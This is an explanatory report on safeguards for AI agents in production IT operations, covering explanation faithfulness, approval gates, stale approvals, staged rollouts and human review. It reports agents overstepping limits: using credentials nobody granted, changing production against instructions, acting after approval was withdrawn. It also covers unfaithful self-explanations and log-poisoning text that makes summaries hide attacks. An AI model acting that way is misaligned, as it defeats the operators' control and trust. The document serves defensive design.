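A system can record exactly what an agent retrieved, but not exactly why the model made its recommendation. The agent's written explanation is more text from the same model and may not give the actual reasons.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one factor and runs the model again. An explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the factor when the change altered the decision, and omits the factor when the decision stayed the same. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, separates two questions: whether changing a factor would change the output, and whether keeping only that factor would preserve it.

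Suppose the checkout agent recommends a rollback and cites a rise in payment errors. An engineer could remove the payment errors from the evidence and rerun the agent several times, because its answers vary. If it keeps recommending the rollback, the payment errors were not necessary to its decision, even though it cited them.

Models often do badly on such tests. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Hints clearly influenced the models' answers, but the models seldom mentioned the hints. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents' plans and stated reasons for using a tool may also be plausible justifications produced after the fact. Much of the underlying research used older models, so the rates may have changed.

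To find causes, Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in 208 runs, changed one thing at a time and let the model choose again, rather than relying on agents' own accounts. In 53 runs, a warning at least halved the harm, which suggests the agent had not seen the hazard. In 42 others, no change did this, not even a warning immediately before the step. Better evidence would help in the first group and the second needs a gate, but an agent's explanation could easily sound the same in both.

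A proposal can be right even if the agent's explanation for it is unfaithful. If errors began after version 42 went live at 14:02 and version 41 is safe to restore, a rollback is reasonable whatever led the model to suggest it. Faithfulness matters more when a team is deciding how much to trust the agent next time. During the incident, the explanation is most useful as a list of claims, each linked to the tool output that supports it.

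In most of the harmful runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no earlier tool output revealed the hazard, so a reviewer could have read the full trace and still missed it. This is a strong reason to require particular evidence in advance.

### Secrets, and too much to read

Giving an agent more context can also expose sensitive data. Logs and configuration files often contain passwords, access tokens and customer data, and an agent with broad read access can copy them into its trace or send them to an outside model supplier. Read access can also enable harmful actions. The PocketOS agent found the token it used to do damage just by reading files.

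Narrow queries help limit the sensitive data an agent reads, as does removing secrets before the model sees the text. In a post on reliable agents, Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) advises against copying secrets into an audit trail. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, pointers to the original data and hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. A reviewer can then open the original with their own permissions and check that it matches what the agent read. But a pointer is useless once someone deletes the original, so this approach depends on how long the organisation keeps its logs.

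The amount of reading is harder to deal with. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 20 incident-response tasks, reports an average of 68 steps and 4 million tokens (word fragments) per run. Much of that is probably the same text, counted each time the agent rereads it. But even if only a twentieth were distinct, a person would have about 150,000 words to read, which would take about ten hours.

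Planted text can also distort summaries. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to summarise security logs that contained attacks. When the attacker's text imitated the log system's own formatting, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or wrongly treated it as harmless. Restricting the model to fixed wording reduced this share to 38%. Most of the misleading summaries did not explicitly label the attack harmless, so a filter looking for that label would have missed them.

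A better compromise is a short list of evidence with the full trace available behind it. In TechRadar's *AI agents are ready to act, but do they understand your business?*, an executive at the insurance software company Guidewire recommends retrieving the smallest set of current, authoritative facts that the task needs, and argues that too much irrelevant material also makes agents less reliable. The article offers no data for this. An agent that chooses what goes on the list can also leave out whatever contradicts its diagnosis, so the team should decide beforehand which items are required, and the screen should list all of them even when the evidence for one is missing.

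## How is a suggestion kept separate from an action?

An agent with good evidence can still propose the wrong change, so someone must be able to reject the proposal before it takes effect. This is only possible if the agent cannot make the change itself.

### Why "ask first" is not enough

Many teams start by telling the agent to ask before it changes anything. The model usually follows this instruction, but it has to judge at every step whether the instruction applies, and nothing else protects the live system if it judges wrongly. Replit's agent had been instructed to change nothing, but it still had credentials for the production database.

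Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly*, an article on agents in high-stakes systems, argues that "prompts are suggestions" and "code is enforcement." Its design removes functions such as `db.drop_table()` from the agent's tools and leaves one function, `emit_policy_proposal()`, which passes a structured request to another program. An agent that misreads its task or is fooled by an attacker can still send a bad request, but the request changes nothing by itself.

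A team can test its setup by asking whether the agent could still change production if the model ignored every instruction. If it could, the separation depends on the model following instructions. The test has to include credentials the agent could find, because the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it.

### Read, propose, execute

Bilal and colleagues' division of an agent's tools into three classes can be written as

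$$T_k = T_k^{\text{read}} \cup T_k^{\text{propose}} \cup T_k^{\text{execute}}.$$

| Class | Example from the checkout incident | Effect on the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch the error rate and the live version | None intended |
| Propose | Request a return to version 41 | None until the gates pass |
| Execute | Set the live version to 41 | Immediate |

A tool's class depends on what its credentials allow, whatever its name. A tool called `run_query` is an execute tool if it accepts any database command and its account can delete tables. A command shell with administrator rights belongs to all three classes. Bilal and colleagues therefore advise against giving agents broad shell access by default, and prefer narrow interfaces for jobs such as validation, change requests and rollback. A tool that takes only a service name and two version numbers is also much easier to check than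 a script.

To propose a change, an agent still has to write something, such as a file or a ticket. This is harmless only while no automation acts on the new text. If a company automatically deploys everything that reaches the main branch of its code, and the agent can merge its own edits into that branch, then merging is an execute tool.

### What the gate decides

Bilal and colleagues write the gate as a function,

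$$g(a, E, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\},$$

where $a$ is the candidate action, $E$ the evidence trace, $\Pi$ the organisation's policy, and $\mathcal{I}$ the invariants, which are conditions that must hold at all times. For the checkout rollback, the policy might permit a return to any version that ran in the past week. An invariant might require at least eight healthy servers, and the evidence would have to include the live version and any database changes. If the database evidence is missing, the function returns "deny" and the incident goes to a person.

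The gate function runs outside the agent, in a program the agent cannot edit, and does not use the agent's confidence as an input. A gate can also be a person, whose reliability is a separate question. Most production changes should pass several gates, any of which can stop them.

A gate is sound if it never allows an action that breaks the rules it checks. A gate that denies everything is also sound, so soundness alone does not make a gate useful. Bilal and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the policies and invariants in the gate's model. It does not cover facts outside the model, outdated evidence, bugs in the checker, or a change that goes wrong while the system is applying it.

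Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured some of these gaps. They wrote safety conditions for 16 infrastructure operations, including rolling back a release and deleting a stored file, and enforced them in a real database. Just before most of the writes, another program changed the data, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the operation unsafe. The gate allowed no unsafe writes across 3,520 such decisions, where its conditions covered every hazard. The team also tested five hazards that the conditions left out, such as adding workers to a job after the quota had run out, and the gate let all five through every time. When the team made the gate read policy from an old copy, it accepted actions whose permission had just been withdrawn.

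Bilal and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to give an agent less authority where the checks are weak. They score a change $\Delta$ as

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta)),$$

where Blast is how much the change could affect, Novelty is how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage is how well the tests exercise whatever it touches. The gate denies anything above a limit. The formula is a template, and a team would have to choose the weights and compare the scores with its own history of incidents.

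### Four working forms

Operations teams already separate proposals from execution in several ways, and an agent can use any of them.

| Form | Proposal | What applies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan and apply | A saved plan file | The apply command, with write credentials | Anyone who can run the command can skip the review |
| Pull request with automated deployment (GitOps) | An edit to configuration files | A deployment program that watches the files | Reviewers may not see the final effects |
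| Change ticket | A description with an approval | A person or a script | The wording may not match the commands |
| Orchestrator | A structured request | The orchestrator, which alone holds write credentials | One program holds every key |

Terraform's plan command compares the configuration with the existing infrastructure and lists what it would create, change or delete. A person reviews the list, and the apply command then makes the changes. The draft *Open Manifesto for AI Agents Touching Production Systems* uses this separation of planning from applying as its model for agents.

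The plan can run with read-only credentials. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, warns in its guide *Running Terraform in automation* that Terraform cannot check whether the planning and applying credentials reach the same resources, so the team has to make sure they belong to the same account. Terraform detects some outdated plans. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each plan contains the serial number of the state record it was based on, and Terraform refuses the plan if the latest record has a different number. This check can miss changes made directly in the cloud, because they do not create a new state record.

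HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats a saved plan as approved when it is passed to the command, even if the plan deletes resources. An agent that can run both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` can therefore approve its own plan without anyone reading it. The write credentials should belong to a separate pipeline that accepts only plans a person has approved.

In GitOps, a shared repository holds the intended configuration, and a program with write credentials keeps the live system in line with it. The agent can only open a pull request, a proposed edit that somebody else merges. HashiCorp recommends running a Terraform plan, which previews the changes, on each pull request to help the reviewer, but Terraform discards that plan and makes a new one after the merge. If the infrastructure has changed in the meantime, the effects may differ from those the reviewer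 approved. Reviewing the final plan as well would catch the difference but add another wait.

Approval of a change ticket can be imprecise. Suppose an engineer approves the ticket "restore the previous checkout version" while the faulty version 42 is live. The ticket then refers to version 41. If a colleague deploys version 43 before anyone acts on the ticket, the same words refer to version 42. A ticket can block unapproved changes only if the deployment tool looks it up and compares its exact values with those of the requested change.

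An orchestrator can check every request against the agent's authority. In Stack Overflow's insurance example, an agent with authority up to £10 million proposes a quote on a £15 million property, and the orchestrator rejects it and sends the case to a senior underwriter. The infrastructure equivalent might be an agent that is allowed to restart services but proposes restoring a database. The article acknowledges that these checks slow every action and that somebody has to write, review and tune the rules. Its argument is based on the design and includes no measurements. An orchestrator that holds every write credential is also an attractive target for attackers.

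### The AOI experiment

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, built and tested an agent system that separates suggestions from actions. The Observer plans the investigation but cannot access the infrastructure. The Probe runs read-only commands. The Executor makes changes, but only with commands that match one of 47 permitted patterns, and the system logs all its actions. A fourth component, the Compressor, shortens the results for the Observer.

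The system was tested on 86 tasks from the AIOpsLab benchmark. It had to notice a fault in 32 of them, locate one in 28, identify the cause of one in 13 and repair one in 13. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single run. STRATUS is an earlier system that also divides the work between several agents.

| Task | Simple agent (GPT-4o mini) | STRATUS (GPT-4o mini) | AOI (GPT-4o mini) | Simple agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
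|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 25.0 | 78.1 | 90.6 | 68.8 |
| Locate | 9.5 | 25.0 | 32.1 | 53.6 |
| Cause | 7.7 | 15.4 | 38.5 | 15.4 |
| Repair | 7.7 | 23.1 | 53.8 | 76.9 |
| All | 14.7 | 43.0 | 58.1 | 57.0 |

The team credits much of the gain to separating reading from writing, which lets the Observer investigate without risking damage and prevents repairs before the diagnosis is ready. That is plausible, but AOI also handles memory and evidence differently from the other systems, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the separation. The results do show that an agent can do well without direct access to the infrastructure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at repairs even with a simple agent, which suggests that repair depends heavily on the model.

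The headline figure of 66.3% comes from a small model, Qwen3-14B, and counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded. The average run solved only 38.6% of all tasks and 23.1% of the repair tasks. On a live system, the failed attempts would also have made changes.

AOI is also weaker evidence about safety than about capability. The benchmark counts solved tasks, not harmful commands. No person approves anything, and the Observer decides when there is enough evidence to call the Executor. In one published run, the Executor recreated a missing storage setting, deleted the storage requests that were stuck without it, and restarted every service. The deletion was safe because the requests were waiting for storage and held no data. But a list of permitted command patterns may not distinguish an empty storage request from one attached to storage that holds a customer database.

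### An approval that is seven minutes old

At 14:10 in the checkout incident, the agent proposes rolling back to version 41. An engineer approves the rollback at 14:15, but the deployment queue is busy. At 14:20 a colleague working on the same alert deploys version 43, which fixes the fault. The rollback reaches the front of the queue at 14:22.

If the system carries it out, version 41 replaces version 43 and the fix disappears. The shop might still work if version 41 can read the newer orders, but the engineer never agreed to remove version 43.

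An approval should name the exact change, the version the engineer saw, and an expiry time, and it should work only once. The gate compares these details with the live system just before making the change.

| Detail | Approval at 14:15 | Situation at 14:22 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Set checkout to version 41 | Set checkout to version 41 | Match |
| Version to replace | 42 | 43 | Deny |
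| Expiry | 14:25 | Three minutes left | Valid |
| Withdrawn or already used | No | No | Valid |

Only the version comparison catches this case, but the other details guard against different failures. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that somebody rewrote. The gate should therefore compare everything it is about to run with everything the engineer saw, including the contents of any script.

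An expiry time helps when nobody has deployed anything since the check. *Approved Too Late* (2026), a paper on self-adjusting systems, points out that a running system keeps changing between a check and the action it permits. For example, traffic might have doubled by 14:45, and version 41 might no longer be able to handle the load.

The engineer might also withdraw the approval at 14:18, while version 42 is still live. A version comparison would pass, so the gate has to check the approval too. The agent may not notice the withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through, although their instructions allowed them to act only while both still held. Without a notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished the task without valid authority in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. With a notice, the counts fell to zero and one, respectively.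 In some of the runs without a notice, the agent had no way to find out, so these results are weak evidence about obedience, but they support checking the approval at the point where the agent's change is applied.

These details must also come from the same approval. Suppose the first engineer's approval to replace version 42 is still valid at 14:22. A second engineer approves replacing version 43, the current version, and then withdraws her approval. If the gate checks separately whether a valid approval exists and whether any approval names the current version, both checks will pass even though no valid approval covers replacing version 43.

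### Version numbers or conditions?

A version comparison blocks some changes that are still safe. If a colleague edits the checkout service's description at 14:20, the record may get a new version number, and the gate will then block a rollback that the shop still needs. The gate can instead check the conditions that justified the action, such as whether the service is still failing.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,600 harmless changes. The version check blocked 80% of the actions and the condition check blocked none. But the version check caught three of the five hazards that the conditions left out, because those three happened to change the record's version number.

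The checkout case also shows how a condition can be met when the action is no longer needed. Suppose the gate permits a rollback whenever the average error rate over the past five minutes exceeds 2%. At 14:22, that average covers three minutes of version 42 at 6%, followed by two minutes of version 43 at 0.2%. The average is about 3.7%, so the gate would approve the rollback of a service that is already healthy. The conditions for a rollback should include the live version but not edits to the description.

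The version number must come from the software that read the live system, not from the agent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the new version happened to match the model's wrong number, so the check passed. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the agents supplied the number, and none did when the software supplied it. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is little reason to depend on that.

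The check and the change must also be one indivisible step. When Zheng and colleagues forced another change between the two, unsafe writes occurred 45.5% of the time, with or without the check. When other changes came at random times, checking first failed in at most 0.2% of attempts, so a team could run such a check for years without noticing the weakness.

When the gate blocks a change, it should tell the agent why. Small models retried the unsafe change 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given another, possibly outdated, reading. They retried it 1.6% of the time when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. The gate would have blocked the retries anyway, but an agent that understands why it was blocked can return to the diagnosis sooner.

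### How AWS applied an outdated plan

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows that conventional software can separate planning from execution and still fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the DNS Planner, produced plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the others could continue if one failed.

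Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. On 19 October one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. By the time the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address, its check was out of date, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one.

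Meanwhile, the second Enactor had started a clean-up that deleted old plans, including the one that was now live. This removed all the network addresses for the regional service and left the automation in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to step in. They restored the address records about two and a half hours after the failure began. Problems in dependent services lasted into the following afternoon.

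Every plan may have been correct when the Planner made it. The system lacked a comparison at the moment of each write, the same protection that stops the checkout rollback at 14:22. The clean-up also needed to check that the plan it was about to delete was not in use. AWS disabled the automation worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning it back on.

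### Rolling out in stages

Even a current, approved change can be wrong, so the system should apply it to a small part of the service first. Suppose the checkout service receives 200 requests a second and version 43 had not fixed the fault. The agent proposes rolling back to version 41, an engineer approves it, and nothing changes before execution.

| Stage | Traffic on version 41 | Time | Stop if |
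|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 minute | More than 2% of requests fail |
| 2 | 25% | 3 minutes | More than 1% fail |
| 3 | 100% | 30 minutes of observation | More than 1% fail for two minutes |

At every stage, a single order that version 41 cannot read also stops the rollout. Software outside the agent measures the results and, if they cross a limit, sends all traffic back to version 43 and alerts the engineer. Version 43 is faulty, but the team at least knows how it fails. Its servers should keep running until the observation ends, so that going back does not require a new deployment.

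The limits depend on traffic. Stage 1 sends 600 requests to version 41. If that version is healthy and fails 0.2% of the time, about one request will fail. If it fails 6% of the time, about 36 will, so the limit of 12 separates the two cases well. A service with one request a second would send only three requests to version 41 in that minute, and at a 6% failure rate all three would succeed 83% of the time. Its team would need a longer stage, a larger share of traffic, or artificial test requests.

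Bilal and colleagues add that a change must be safe at every moment of the rollout and not only at the end:

$$\forall t \in [0, T]: \ \mathcal{I}(x_t) = 1,$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$ and $T$ is when the rollout finishes. During stages 1 and 2 both versions take orders and share a database. Each version could be safe by itself while the mixture is not, for example if version 41 overwrites a field that version 43 needs.

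A rollback also can't undo every effect of a change. Returning to an older version does not refund a customer whose card the shop charged twice, or recall a confirmation email. The proposal should list such effects separately, with a plan for correcting them.

### Does separation slow recovery?

The shop's requests keep failing during the wait for approval from 14:10 to 14:15. At 200 requests a second and a 6% failure rate, 720 fail every minute, or about 3,600 over the five minutes.

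Most of this delay comes from waiting for a person. Stage 1 adds only a minute, and the software checks add very little. Santos-Grueiro's gate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds, and Zheng and colleagues' typical checks took a fraction of a millisecond. A team can reduce the wait by approving a narrow action in advance. For example, a rule might let the agent restore the previous checkout version once, within 15 minutes of a deployment, if the error rate has increased at least tenfold and the database format has not changed. The proposal would still pass through the gate, but nobody would have to answer a message at 14:10.

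This answer works for faults the team has foreseen. In an unfamiliar incident no rule applies, so the agent must still wait for human approval, but that is also when it is most likely to be wrong.

### Can harmless steps add up to harm?

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose no single change may remove more than two servers, and an agent trying to save money reduces the checkout service from 12 servers to 10, then to 8, 6 and 4. Each change is within the limit, but four servers cannot handle the evening traffic.

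A rule about the resulting state works better than a rule about the size of each step. If the service must always have at least eight servers, the gate denies any reduction that would leave fewer, however small the reduction is. More generally, if the system starts in a state that satisfies such rules, called invariants, and the gate allows only changes that preserve them, no sequence of allowed changes can break them. This guarantee fails if somebody makes changes outside the gate, or if nobody wrote the invariant that mattered. For example, an agent might silence an alert for maintenance and later deploy a faulty version, and the gate would block the deployment only if a rule required the alert to be active during deployments.

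Limits on change over time help when actions combine in ways nobody foresaw. After the October outage, AWS said it was adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, can remove when it moves traffic elsewhere after failed health checks. Under the "Rule of Two" in the *Open Manifesto*, an agent without outside supervision must not process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change their state all at once. The rule is rough, and many useful operational agents would need all three abilities, since reading logs means reading text that strangers can influence. Splitting the abilities between agents helps only if the agent that makes changes does not simply obey the one that reads the logs.

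### Can reading cause changes?

Some operations that look like reading change the system. Reading a message from a queue may remove it, and opening a badly designed web address may trigger an action. A large query can also slow an already overloaded database, a particular risk during an incident. Teams can limit how long queries run and how many the agent sends, and can have it query a copy of the database. The copy may be out of date, so the gate still has to check the live system before any change.

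Planning tools are a less obvious risk because they are only meant to suggest changes. HashiCorp warns that a Terraform plan file contains a full copy of the configuration, the recorded state and any variables, which may include passwords. If a pipeline passes secrets to Terraform for each pull request, anyone who can open a pull request can discover them. A configuration file can also make Terraform run an outside program during planning. An agent that can only edit files and request plans might therefore run code with whatever credentials the planning machine holds, so that machine should have read-only credentials and no production secrets.

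## When should a person approve, and does approval work?

Human approval protects a live system only if the organisation asks for it on the right changes and the reviewers can tell good changes from bad ones. Even a gate that perfectly enforces an engineer's decision will let a bad change through if the engineer approves it.

### Sorting changes by risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Impact is how much damage a mistake would do, likelihood is how often this kind of change goes wrong, and reversibility is whether the team could undo it completely. For the online shop in the checkout incident, the ratings might look like this:

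| Change | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Can the team undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of 12 checkout servers | A few failed requests | Low | Yes, within a minute | None, if a rule already allows it |
| Roll back the checkout service | Affects every paying customer | Moderate | Mostly, but not every order | One engineer, or a narrow standing rule |
| Change a firewall rule | Lost connections or exposed data | Moderate | The rule, but not a data leak | One engineer who knows the network |
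| Delete a production database | Loss of the company's records | Low, but hard to judge | Only from a separate backup | Two people, one of whom runs the command |

Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a guide for engineers, bases an agent's autonomy on how reversible a change is and on its "blast radius", meaning how widely a mistake would spread, but not on how likely a mistake is. An agent may act alone only when a change is both narrow and easy to undo. When a change is hard to undo and its effects would spread, the agent may only suggest it, and a person carries it out. Microsoft puts production deployments, role assignments and changes to network security groups (a kind of firewall) in this category. The guide's table has no row for a change that is easy to undo but affects everyone, which describes many rollbacks. Likelihood helps there, because a team that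 has often rolled back a service without trouble has some reason to approve the next rollback in advance.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how quickly it does damage. Microsoft gives the example of a change to a shared setting in a deployment pipeline, which an engineer can undo in theory but which may do damage within seconds.

The same command can belong in different rows. Restarting one of 12 servers is routine unless it is the only healthy one. In the DataTalks.Club case, `terraform destroy` would have been low risk if the state file had listed only the duplicate resources, but it listed the whole production platform. The rating should therefore depend on the exact resources a change would affect, not on its description.

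The list of changes that need strict approval can be short. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. A model classified the calls. About half of them came from software engineering, so the share could be higher in IT operations.

### Who sets the threshold?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to set the risk threshold above which a person must approve an action. An agent that has misunderstood a change will probably misjudge the risk too, because it relies on the same mistaken understanding to assess it. In the harmful runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agents never named the hazard beforehand, so they would have had little reason to ask for approval.

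An agent's goal can also distort how it judges risk. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots, because its goal is to maximise uptime. If that agent also decided which changes need human approval, it could classify this one as routine maintenance.

An agent can ask for approval even when the rules don't require it. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not have stopped at the right moments. A sensible rule lets the agent raise an action's risk rating but never lower it.

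Individual users are not much better placed to set the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Each user saves their own time, but on shared infrastructure other people suffer much of the harm from a mistake, so the team that owns the service should set the threshold.

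### Do people catch bad proposals?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% in March and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 2% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 98%.

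A better measure is how many harmful requests people catch. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

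The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer responsible for a real checkout service might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic reviewer as a replacement for the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is very low for obviously dangerous commands, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Users reject larger decisions more often. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate does not show that they catch more dangers.

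Reviewers of real software also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The same projects' approval rate for human-written code fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code.

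The agents may have improved during the study, which would make approving more of their work reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. A follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of habituation in the language of about 26,900 review comments and reported mixed results. The standard language measures missed a drift in individual reviewers' style that another method detected, but reviewers can change their style without becoming less attentive.

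Adding approvers does not always help. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites research by DORA, a long-running programme on software delivery, which found that approval by an external change board delayed releases without reducing failures. A reviewer who knows the service and can read the evidence is probably more useful than one chosen for seniority.

### When the agent's advice changes the reviewer's mind

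An attentive reviewer can still be wrong because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice or to miss problems that the automation did not flag. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to give an alert, its users missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for people without the aid.

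Anthropic tested a related effect on 50 analysts in October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms was worth expanding. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers secretly told each agent to argue for one of the options, chosen at random, without distorting the data.

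The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, but in only 6% when it agreed. When explaining their decisions, 77% reused the agent's arguments, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a good argument for a reasonable option is not an error. The effect on the final recommendation was also weaker, with 54% recommending expansion when the agent's preferred method favoured it, compared with 36% when it did not. The experiment shows that an agent can change experts' minds without their noticing, but it does not show that they would approve a dangerous change.

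TecnoAndroid reports five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When people saw deliberately false AI suggestions, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little. The results suggest that a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review worked, although the participants were not engineers reviewing their own systems.

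As a precaution, the team can show the reviewer the evidence and ask for a diagnosis before revealing the agent's. This will not stop people from changing their minds, since the analysts gave up 60% of their stated preferences when the agent objected. But it leaves a record of the disagreement, and the team can require a second reviewer whenever the two diagnoses differ.

### Losing the skill to intervene

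The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how designers automate the work they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* explains that a system that usually runs well gives its operators few chances to practise, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The article's example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected suddenly and pilots with little practice at flying by hand responded wrongly.

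The same could happen to an operations team. If an agent diagnoses every ordinary fault, engineers see only the faults it cannot diagnose, and must handle them without the experience they used to gain from ordinary ones. They also lose some of the knowledge they need to decide whether to approve the agent's proposals.

Software engineers already worry that relying on an AI agent may erode the technical skills they need to supervise it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and a summary of the study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, describes this concern. The study relied on people's own reports and did not measure their skills.

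Teams can slow this loss by having engineers diagnose some minor incidents without the agent and rehearse rollbacks and database restores by hand. This makes some recoveries slower. The incidents that need no approval are the best ones for practice, because an error in them would do little harm.

### Sixty proposals a shift

Suppose an agent makes 60 proposals during an eight-hour shift and an engineer spends four minutes reviewing each. The reviews take four hours. If 2% of the proposals are harmful, there are 1.2 harmful ones per shift on average. An engineer who catches 70% of them lets through 0.36 per shift, or about one every three shifts.

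More generally, the number of harmful changes that pass in a shift is

$$M = N h (1 - s c),$$

where $N$ is the number of proposals, $h$ is the harmful share, $s$ is the share of harmful proposals that reach a reviewer, and $c$ is the share of those that the reviewer catches.

Suppose that only the riskiest tenth of proposals need review. The engineer then has six to read, and could spend 20 minutes on each and still finish in half the time. The table shows the results if the extra time raises the catch rate to 90%, for different assumptions about how well the risk rating picks out harmful proposals. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment, and the other numbers are illustrative.

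| What the engineer reviews | Time per shift | Harmful proposals that reach review | Catch rate | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, four minutes each | 4 hours | 100% | 70% | One every 3 shifts |
| All 60, as carefully as Anthropic's testers | 4 hours | 100% | 13.6% | One every shift |
| Riskiest 6, four minutes each | 24 minutes | 80% | 70% | One every 2 shifts |
| Riskiest 6, 20 minutes each | 2 hours | 80% | 90% | One every 3 shifts |
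| Riskiest 6, with a poor risk rating | 2 hours | 30% | 90% | About one every shift |

With a good risk rating, selective review lets through about as many harmful changes as reviewing everything, but takes half the time. The harmful changes it lets through are also less serious. Among the riskiest tenth of changes, the number of harmful ones that get through falls from about one every three and a half shifts to one every ten, and the rules rated most of the remaining ones as low risk.

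Selective review may also help people stay alert, because a larger share of the proposals they see is harmful. In this example, about one in six of the riskiest proposals is harmful, compared with one in 50 overall. Approving nearly identical proposals for four hours is similar to watching for rare signals. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the late 1940s, people doing that became much worse at spotting the signals within half an hour, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*.

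The weak point is the risk rating. If the rules treat a database deletion as routine clean-up, nobody will review it. The team therefore needs to check a random sample of the changes that skipped review. Otherwise it can't estimate $s$ and will learn of a bad rating only from an incident. Automated gates should still check all 60 proposals.

### Approve each action, or supervise?

There are two main views about where people should spend their attention. One is that a person should approve every consequential action before the agent takes it. The other is that the agent should act within limits while a person supervises it and can interrupt or reverse what it does.

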